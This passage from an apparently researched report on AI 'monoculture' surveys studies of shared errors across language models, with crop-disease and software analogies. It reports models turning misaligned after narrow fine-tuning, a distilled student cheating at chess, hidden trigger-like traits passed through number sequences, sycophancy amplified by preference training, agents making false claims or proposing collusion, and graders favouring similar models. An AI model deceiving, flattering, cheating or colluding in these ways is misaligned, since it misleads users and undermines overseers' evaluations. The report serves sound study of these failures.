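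### Fine-tuned versions of one base model

A family of fine-tuned models resembles the hybrids of 1970, in which breeders varied the genes in the nucleus but kept the same cytoplasm. It also resembles a set of software applications built on one code library. But the cytoplasm passed through each cross intact, and the library file is the same in every application. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so no part has to stay the same. Only experiments can show whether the base model's weaknesses survive fine-tuning.

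Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component sharing hypothesis in *Picking on the Same Person* and ran an early test of it. They counted a systemic failure whenever every model in a group got the same person wrong, then divided the observed rate of these failures by the rate expected if the models erred independently. For two models that each err on 10% of people, the expected rate is 1%, so if both err on the same 3% of people, the ratio is 3.

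In one experiment, one model judged from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing earrings, and another judged whether the same celebrity was wearing a necklace. The researchers trained some of these pairs from scratch on the photographs and made others by fine-tuning the foundation model CLIP. For the rest, they used linear probing, which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top of it. Under the component sharing hypothesis, the linearly probed pairs should have failed together most often and the pairs trained from scratch least often.

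The models trained from scratch failed together most, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the photograph collection that the others had learned to ignore from CLIP's much larger training set. If so, the models trained from scratch also shared something important, their only source of data.

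A second experiment used the language model RoBERTa to classify reviews, news and other text. Probing again produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning. But a method that changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's weights produced about the same uniformity as fine-tuning, which can change them all. The number of weights two models share is therefore a poor predictor of how alike their failures will be.

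These results are now mainly of historical interest because CLIP and RoBERTa are small compared with current models. Each model in a group also had a different task, whereas organisations today often give the same task to models that write text.

Huang and Cai studied a situation closer to the present one. For each model, they recorded how far pressure from the user shifted its verdict on each of 240 stories. They then tested which earlier model best predicted that pattern, after allowing for stories on which the earlier model wavered without pressure. For six finished models that developers had fine-tuned from shared bases, predicting from the model's own previous stage of training removed 85 to 98% of the remaining error. Predicting from the best sibling, another model from the same base, removed at most 44%, and predicting from the base itself removed at most 15%. On the peanut story,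 the user's opinion raised the probability of reversal only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, compared with 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3.

Sibling models still tended to give way on the same stories. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of the stories on which one large model, Tülu-3 70B, gave way most. Half of the stories on a sibling's list were also on Tülu's, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. Some of that overlap may come from stories on which almost any model gives way.

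Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before they train it on rewards. Five models in the study skipped the first stage and kept more of the base, which removed 33 to 94% of their remaining error. As with probing in 2022, how a model was adapted made a large difference. Huang and Cai can't tell whether the data, the method or the length of training was responsible, because all three changed together. Their 240 English stories, with only two possible verdicts, also cover a small part of what people ask.

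### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses that the base model did not have. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure computer code. It began giving harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects.

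Narrow fine-tuning has led to misaligned answers in several models and subjects, to different degrees. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the share of misaligned answers from a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three narrow fine-tunes on 168 questions from outside their subjects, with eight answers to each question. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. The two studies used different tests, so their figures do not show which model is more vulnerable.

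Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, because a model picks its words at random and a single answer is weak evidence of how it usually responds. Average harmlessness scores for different questions could range from 73 to 99. On two large sets of questions, a question's score after fine-tuning on bad data was weakly related to its score in the pre-trained model, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in later scores. The researchers point out that the starting model does not determine everything, because different sets of bad data did not produce nearly identical results on every question.

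Training data that looks harmless can cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. A hospital group that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters therefore has reason to test it on subjects the letters never mention.

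Side effects of fine-tuning resemble crop traits that breeders wanted but that also made the plants vulnerable to disease, such as Texas cytoplasm in corn or the crown rust resistance gene in oats. In models, the side effect depends on the starting model, the fine-tuning data and the question asked. So separate fine-tuning makes organisations' models differ, but some of the differences can be new faults.

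Brand names are a weak guide to how models differ. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents did business by email. Depending on the model, 3.5 to 38.1% of emails were misaligned, for example because they made false claims or proposed collusion. This share had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points among versions in one company's family, compared with about 2 points between the averages of different families. The gap is exaggerated because averages vary less than individual versions do. Still, the results give a buyer little reason to assume that two versions from one company will behave alike, or that a version from another company will behave differently.

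### Models distilled from one teacher

Distilling a model is like writing a program to imitate an existing one without seeing its code. The new program reproduces the original's visible behavior, but normally not the bugs that never showed. Similarly, a plant breeder who starts with unrelated stock and selects for the look of an admired variety gets the look without the hidden genes. If distillation worked this way, a developer could keep unwanted traits out of a new model by removing every example of them from the teacher's outputs.

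In an experiment on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

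Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. When teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved when it acquired the trait. The same numbers would have a different effect on a model with different weights. Later work traced much of the signal to a few "divergence tokens". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that these are the points in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. A filter that looks for mentions of owls would not catch these tokens, but leaving them out of the training removes most of the transfer.

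Dubiński and colleagues found that the student can pick up more than a taste for an animal:

- They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never on prompts with a man's name or no name.
- A student of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training.
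- A student that learned from a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its own counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8%.

The students always fell short of their teachers, and how much passed from teacher to student depended on the details of training. In these experiments, the teacher and student always had the same base model.

Researchers disagree about whether models need a common base for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no clear transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but much less of it. They trained many students on teachers' number sequences and counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal more readily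 than any student in a control group. The table gives the share of students that did so and their typical gain.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
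| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The disagreement is partly about the size of the effect. An effect of one or two points is easy to miss with a few student models, and Tang and colleagues tested thousands. Their main models had about 160 million weights, far fewer than commercial models. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at language.

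The advantage of a common base largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of the finished text. In that setting, a fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a teacher from the student's own base had no consistent advantage. A company that distils its own large model into a small one has those probabilities. A company that collects answers from a rival's hosted model usually gets only the text, so it is less likely to acquire hidden traits this way unless the two models have a common base. (Whether a distilled model also inherits its teacher's openness to attack is a question for the section on attackers.)

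### Separately built models

Different European potato varieties lacked strong resistance to late blight in 1845 because the disease was new to Europe and growers had never had a reason to select for resistance. Separately built models may likewise share gaps because their developers trained them on similar data and rewarded similar behaviour. Two software companies can also write their programs independently and make the same mistake if both follow the same faulty specification.

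Bommasani and colleagues tested how shared training data affects simple prediction models. Using records of 1,000 German credit contracts, one model predicted whether a person was a good credit risk and another predicted whether the loan was above a certain size. Using American census data, three models predicted a person's employment, income and health insurance, respectively. The researchers trained the models in each group either on data about the same people or on separate samples from the same population.

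Models trained on the same people generally failed together more often than models trained on different people from the same population, although there were exceptions. Error rates were almost the same in both cases, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference in shared failures. That difference shrank as the samples grew, because models learn much the same thing from large samples of one population. Similarly, if two companies each collect a large part of the public internet, their language models may learn the same errors even where the exact pages differ. But this extrapolates from small tables of data to a very different kind of system.

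Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is the clearest case of a weakness shared across companies. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their experiment, with no clear trend over time. *SWAY* (2026) also measures sycophancy in models from several companies, and its scores differ a good deal. When users stated an opinion plainly and with medium confidence, Mistral's model scored 0.68, Llama 0.64 and Google's Gemma 0.42, while three Claude models scored about 0.2. Phrasing mattered as much as the company. Claude Opus scored 0.51 when users put a strong opinion as a command and almost zero when they put it as a question.

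One explanation lies in how developers train models on human preferences, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the consequences.

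In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βR*), where *R* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores 0.5 more than every answer that corrects it, and *β* is 2. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. A model that agreed with the false belief 40% of the time before training would agree about 64% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 2% of the time would rise to only about 5%. So two companies can train with the same flawed reward and end up with very different amounts of sycophancy, depending on how often their models agreed with false beliefs before training.

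Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they scored 64 answers that went along with the user's mistaken suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from larger batches increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so training with the same reward model can have either effect, depending on the question.

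The training objective is only part of the cause. Huang and Cai followed 30 models from 10 families through training and found that most already gave way to users before any preference training. In one OLMo model, the tendency to abandon a verdict more than doubled within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Later training raised or lowered the tendency by a median of 0.11 on a probability scale. Shared data probably gives many models this tendency, and preference training then strengthens or weakens it.

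Sycophancy also differs from blight in its effects. Blight killed susceptible potatoes in Belgium and Ireland in the same way, whereas a sycophantic model tends to agree with each user, so people with opposite views can get opposite answers from the same weights. Shapira and colleagues note that a bias towards agreement can favour both sides of the same debate. Answers match only when users make the same mistake, as they might over a popular myth or a widely shared news story. In that case, a second model from another company may well agree with them too.

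A common weakness can also do less harm than its prevalence suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how consulting an AI would affect people's choices in their experiment, and 82% expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Instead, it brought choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The chatbot flattered people and favoured their side of the argument, but it also gave them useful information, which appears to have outweighed the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more agreeable, most of that benefit disappeared, and people's choices no longer differed significantly from those of people without a chatbot.

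## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Two models can have much the same training data and the same tendency to flatter users, and still be wrong about different cases. To measure how often they fail together, researchers have to test both on the same cases, with known answers, and count the ones both get wrong. Software engineers did this in the 1980s with programs that different people had written to do the same job.

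### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a voting program takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs will fail together once in a million runs. Engineers put pairs of programs into the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into railway signalling around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs disagree, the signals turn red.

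Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people working alone on a hard problem still make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary cases. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every version.

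Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs, alongside a trusted "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. They recorded a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from the gold program's, or if the program hit a run-time error.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did, independent failures would have given only about a one in 5,000 chance that eight or more programs would fail together on at least one of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to their conclusion as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog.

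Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements and said the experiment tested only whether versions fail independently. Several versions may still be better than one, but an engineer who multiplies their failure rates together will overestimate the benefit. The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started generating many programs from one specification.

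### Why independent authors fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let *q* be the proportion of them whose version would fail on a given input. Now pick two of these people at random. On that input each one's program fails with probability *q*, and because they worked separately, both fail with probability *q*². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of *q*². Independent failures would instead give the square of the average of *q*, which is *p*². The difference between the two is, by definition, the variance of *q*:

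chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of *q*

Unless every input is equally hard, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers work entirely separately.

The same reasoning applies to AI models from different companies. Suppose that 10% of cases are hard and 90% are easy, and that each of two models gets 41% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy cases wrong. Within each group of cases, the models' errors are independent.

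| Type of case | Share of cases | Each model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.8% |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All cases | 100% | 5% | 1.7% |

Each model is wrong on 5% of cases overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of cases, but they are both wrong nearly seven times as often. Dividing the variance of *q* (0.0144) by *p*(1−*p*) (0.0475) gives a correlation *r* of about 0.3. If each of the 100 hospitals used a different model of this kind, the number of hospitals whose model is wrong would have a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 2.2 under independence.

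This is the same formula for *r* that applied to identical copies of one model whose answers vary from run to run. A correlation of 0.3 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the models are copies of a single model or come from makers with nothing in common.

Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in majority votes. With three such models, the majority would be wrong on about 3.7% of cases, compared with about 0.7% if their errors were independent. A vote helps only on inputs that each version gets right more often than not. On an input that most versions get wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

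### Hundreds of language models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in two public collections of multiple-choice results. One, from Stanford's HELM project, has the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option questions. The other, from the company Hugging Face, has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options.

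Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question had three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Every pair in the Hugging Face data, and 97.5% of the pairs in HELM, matched more often than random guessing would predict.

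Some pairs of models were nearly indistinguishable. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from comparing their answers.

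More accurate models also made more similar errors. On HELM, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer to about 13.5 percentage points more of the questions both got wrong than an average pair did. Having the same maker added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, being one standard deviation more accurate added 5 points, less than having the same maker (6.6) or the same base architecture (7.6).

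In a third test, 20 models from five companies scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues scored 450 of the pairings by hand. They counted the difference between a model's score and the human score as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models' errors agree, because an odd human score shifts every model's error for that pairing in the same direction.

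### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models could choose the same wrong answer every time they both erred, and still err together very rarely. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that takes in all the questions. It starts from an older one, error consistency:

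error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if the models kept the same accuracies but made errors independently. In the worked example, observed agreement is 93.4% and chance agreement is 90.5%, so error consistency is (93.4 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.3. When two models have equal error rates, error consistency equals the correlation *r*.

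Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers as agreement and uses the probability each model assigned to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results. CAPA therefore rates two models as similar if one splits its confidence 49 to 51 between two options and the other splits it 51 to 49, although their top choices differ.

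In the worked example, suppose the questions have four options and the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of their shared errors, as the average pair did on HELM. If each model puts all its confidence in one answer, they agree on about 92.7% of questions, compared with 90.3% expected by chance, and CAPA is about 0.25. When they agree, their answer is wrong about 1.1% of the time, but it would be wrong only about 0.09% of the time if the models were independent and picked wrong answers at random. A matching answer from a second model is still good evidence, since each model alone is wrong 5% of the time, but matching answers are wrong about 12 times as often as under independence.

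Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. To keep families of related models from distorting the result, they compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

The correlation between two models' errors can rise even if they don't fail together more often. In the worked example, suppose developers cut the error rate on easy cases from 1% to 0.1% but make no progress on hard ones. The correlation rises from 0.30 to about 0.375 because a larger share of the remaining errors falls on cases that both models get wrong, but the two models still fail together on 1.7% of cases. Software engineers expect something similar from debugging. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of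 Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between the reliability that each version gains from testing and the variety that the versions may lose. Developers who improve their models against the same public tests may also be making them more reliable but less varied.

Both studies also tested an earlier generation of models. Those that Kim and colleagues list as each company's latest are from 2024. All the questions had fixed options or scores, so neither study measures shared mistakes in the long written answers that people mostly ask for.

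### When one model marks another

Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for treating an output as correct whenever two program versions agreed, because an error that both made could go unnoticed. Many developers now use one model to mark another's answers because human marking is slow and expensive, and errors the two models share could go unnoticed in the same way.

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate HELM model from each company to grade all the others, with the grader's own answers as the answer key. A wrong answer was therefore counted as correct if the grader had chosen it too. As a result, every grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, often most of all for those from its own company. It also underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

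Goel and colleagues found the same bias with written answers. A large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Meta's model 51%. Across nine marking models, models whose mistakes were more like the marker's got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. A company that checks for shared errors with a model instead of an answer key will therefore tend to miss them.

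### How much agreement should we expect?

Any claim that models agree too much needs a null model, which is an assumption about how independent models would behave. Kim and colleagues assumed that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. But exam questions often have one tempting wrong answer. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 70% of the models that err choose one of them while 15% choose each of the others. Two independent models that both err will then match about 53.5% of the time, which is most of the way from the 33% expected if they chose at random to HELM's 60%. A mistake in the answer key would raise agreement even more, because good models would all choose the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that some questions may be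 harder.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the study with Kim. The three researchers reanalysed the same two collections, with a slightly different set of models in each, using item response theory, a method that psychologists use to score exams. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability *θ*. Each item has a number *d* for how easy it is and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

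chance that the model gets the item right = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted the curve to the data, then subtracted the predicted chance of a right answer from each model's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They measured how these differences correlated between models. A positive correlation means the models agree more than their abilities and the items' difficulty can explain.

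When the analysis treated every question as equally difficult, the leftover correlations were strongly positive, slightly higher than with the methods of the two earlier studies. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this analysis, most of the apparent monoculture comes from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones.

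Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but they found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and inferred that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because the tests differ. Goel and colleagues compared similarity at different levels of difficulty, whereas Jo and colleagues used a much more flexible method that estimates a separate difficulty for every answer option on every question. If nearly every model picks the same wrong option, this method treats the option as hard to reject and does not count the agreement as excess. But the models may all pick it because they learned the same error from the same web pages, which is the kind of sharing that critics of monoculture worry about.

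### The choice of models changes the answer

Jo and colleagues also showed that the apparent difficulty of a question depends on which models answer it. They first analysed only the OpenAI models in HELM, which probably have much of their design and training in common. The leftover correlations among these models looked like noise. As the researchers added models from other companies, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared and grew.

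They repeated the test on a simpler task, predicting from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained 40 models of one type (random forests, which combine many decision trees) and 17 of two other types. The random forests did not appear correlated on their own, but adding the other types, and then 25 artificial models that succeeded or failed independently, revealed the correlation.

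If every model in a study learned the same mistake, the data can't show whether the models share a flaw or the question is just hard. Only a model that gets the question right can show that the failure was avoidable. The Wisconsin seed field of 1967 allowed this kind of comparison because healthy male plants stood beside the blighted mother plants. In a field with only mother plants, the damage might have looked like the result of a bad season. Jo and colleagues conclude that the stronger a monoculture is, the harder it is to measure.

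An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and miss real dependence. Jo and colleagues prove that a null model with enough freedom can explain any pattern of results without any dependence between the AI models. For example, it could give each question a hidden property that lists exactly which AI models will get it right. Given that list, no agreement remains to explain, even among exact copies. So a finding of "no excess agreement" means little unless the analyst can defend what the null model allows for. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, trying several reasonable versions, and investigating any differences in the results.

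When Jo and colleagues followed this advice themselves, giving each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the results differed between the two collections. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into a single scale that closely tracked accuracy. This could mean that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are too alike for the data to show otherwise, and the researchers could not tell which. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that lined up with developer and model family, but not with overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

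### A different cause, the same failures

The table describes the two models from the worked example, again assuming that they give the same wrong answer on 60% of their shared errors.

| Measure | These two models | Two independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1.7% of cases | 0.25% of cases |
| Correlation of errors | 0.30 | 0 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| CAPA | 0.25 | 0 |
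| Correlation of errors among equally hard cases | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows no monoculture because difficulty accounts for every shared error in the example. But both models are still wrong on 1.7% of cases, and a patient with a hard case is no better off if the models failed independently given its difficulty. *Monoculture Robust Learning* defines the harm from the affected person's point of view, as "conjunctive error", the chance that every model is wrong about the same person, whatever the reason.

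The cause of a shared error still matters for choosing a remedy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* distinguishes errors that come from the data from errors that come from chance events in training. Retraining on the same data can correct an error caused by chance, but usually not one caused by the data. The paper's example is a rare group of qualified applicants. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to the group and several companies train on the same 3,000 records. There is about a 5% chance that the records include nobody from the group. If so, every company's model may reject the group's members, however many times the companies retrain. If each of two companies had collected its own 3,000 records, the chance that both would miss the group would be about 0.25%.

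If a case is hard because the input lacks necessary information, as when a scan is too blurred to read, a model with different training data will probably fail too. If it is hard only for models that learned from the same web pages, a person or a differently trained model may find it easy. Item response theory cannot separate these possibilities when the only answers it has are the models' own. (Whether a second model is worth having in each case is the subject of a later section.)

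An organisation can measure its own joint failures without settling the cause. It needs cases from its own work with answers that it trusts, and it has to run both models on all of them. If model A is wrong on a share *p*₁ of the cases, model B on a share *p*₂, and both on a share *J*, then

*r* = (*J* − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

Suppose model A gets 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, model B gets 40 wrong, and both get 18 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 2.4. The correlation *r* between their errors is about 0.34. With only 18 joint errors, this estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5. A test on 100 cases would be much weaker, since it would yield about two joint errors, compared with almost none if the errors were independent. A test that leaves out the hard cases will also make the models look more independent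 than they are in use.

### Whether shared errors reach human judgments

Many people consult chatbots before making up their own minds, so errors that several models share could also make people's judgments more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect among forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a single community forecast.

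Spiro first asked three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error was the probability the model gave minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation was then about 0.78. He compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

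That overstates the case, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they judge independently. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of heads in a series of coin tosses, each starting from 50% and adding their own random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On average, both forecasts are too low when a coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.86, although neither forecaster has influenced the other and they share no bias. Part of the 0.77 must likewise come from outcomes that surprised everyone, so it can't be used as *r* in the hospital formula. Some of the models' errors were avoidable, though, since the community forecast had a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

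Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced the forecasters. He took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and compared the last community forecast from before that November with the first one after the start of February 2023. The community had moved towards both the models' forecasts and the eventual truth. Once Spiro controlled for the movement towards the truth, a gap of 10 percentage points between the community and the models was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

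This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. Spiro calculates that the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the community figure is a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would barely move. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so the test could detect chatbots' influence only if earlier chatbots had made similar errors.

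Finally, Spiro compared the kinds of question on which people and models erred. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases across five subject areas correlated with the models' at 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what he would expect if people had been copying the models. He suggests that the models had learned biases that people already held. Both correlations are fragile, because they rest on only five subject areas and the later period had just 60 questions. If he is right, a person reviewing a model's forecast may share its bias without ever having consulted a model.

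## How pathogens and attackers find the weak point

A weakness shared across a population does no harm until something finds it and reaches the members that have it. In crops, a pathogen evolves to exploit the weakness, and the disease then spreads from plant to plant. In computing, people look for weaknesses, and some write programs that spread by themselves. An AI model can fail without a pathogen or an attacker, because an ordinary question can trigger a mistake, and that mistake does not change any other model's weights. But people also attack AI models, and models that exchange data or messages can pass faults to one another.

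### How wide planting defeats a resistance gene

Many resistance genes, including the four that breeders brought into potatoes, let a plant detect one protein that a pathogen makes. The plant then confines the infection to the place where it began, as *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* explains. Biologists call the pathogen's gene for this protein an avirulence gene. The plant pathologist Harold Flor found that each such resistance gene has a matching avirulence gene in the pathogen, a pattern called the gene-for-gene relation.

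A pathogen escapes detection if it stops making the protein or makes a different version of it. In *Multiple Translocation of the AVR-Pita Effector Gene among Chromosomes*, a study of the fungus that causes rice blast, the possible causes include small mutations, stray pieces of DNA that land inside the gene, and loss of the whole gene. Surveys of large fungal populations have found that outright loss is common. (Race T, the corn fungus of 1970, instead gained the genes for its toxin.)

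These changes arise by chance, regardless of the crop. A spore that has lost the protein gains an advantage only where plants can detect the protein. If most plants in a field can, the spore can infect most of the crop without competition from spores that still carry the protein.

A simple calculation gives the size of this advantage. Suppose that a share *c* of the plants in a region carry the resistance gene and that spores land on plants at random. The ordinary strain can infect only the plants without the gene, while the new strain can infect all of them. In each generation, the ratio of the new strain to the ordinary one then grows by a factor of 1/(1−*c*). If the new strain starts at one spore in a million, it catches up with the ordinary strain after this many generations:

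| Share of plants with the gene | Growth factor per generation | Generations to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 131 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 |
| 99% | 100 | 3 |

Losing the protein may also reduce the number of offspring the new strain leaves. If it leaves a fraction *s* fewer, the factor becomes (1−*s*)/(1−*c*), and the new strain becomes more common only if *c* is greater than *s*. If *s* is 5%, a resistance gene planted on 3% of the land would not favour the new strain. These numbers are only illustrative, because real spores mostly land near the plant they came from, but they show why a gene that works well on a few farms can fail soon after everyone adopts it.

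Breeders release a resistant variety, farmers plant it widely, the pathogen adapts, and the variety becomes susceptible. Plant scientists call this a boom-and-bust cycle. New resistant varieties of rice have often failed within a few years. Canola, an oilseed crop, lost the protection of several single genes against a disease called blackleg within three to five years, according to *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles*. A new race of stem rust, Ug99, overcame the gene *Sr31*, which wheat breeders had used widely. Severe epidemics followed in East Africa in 2004, according to *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection*.

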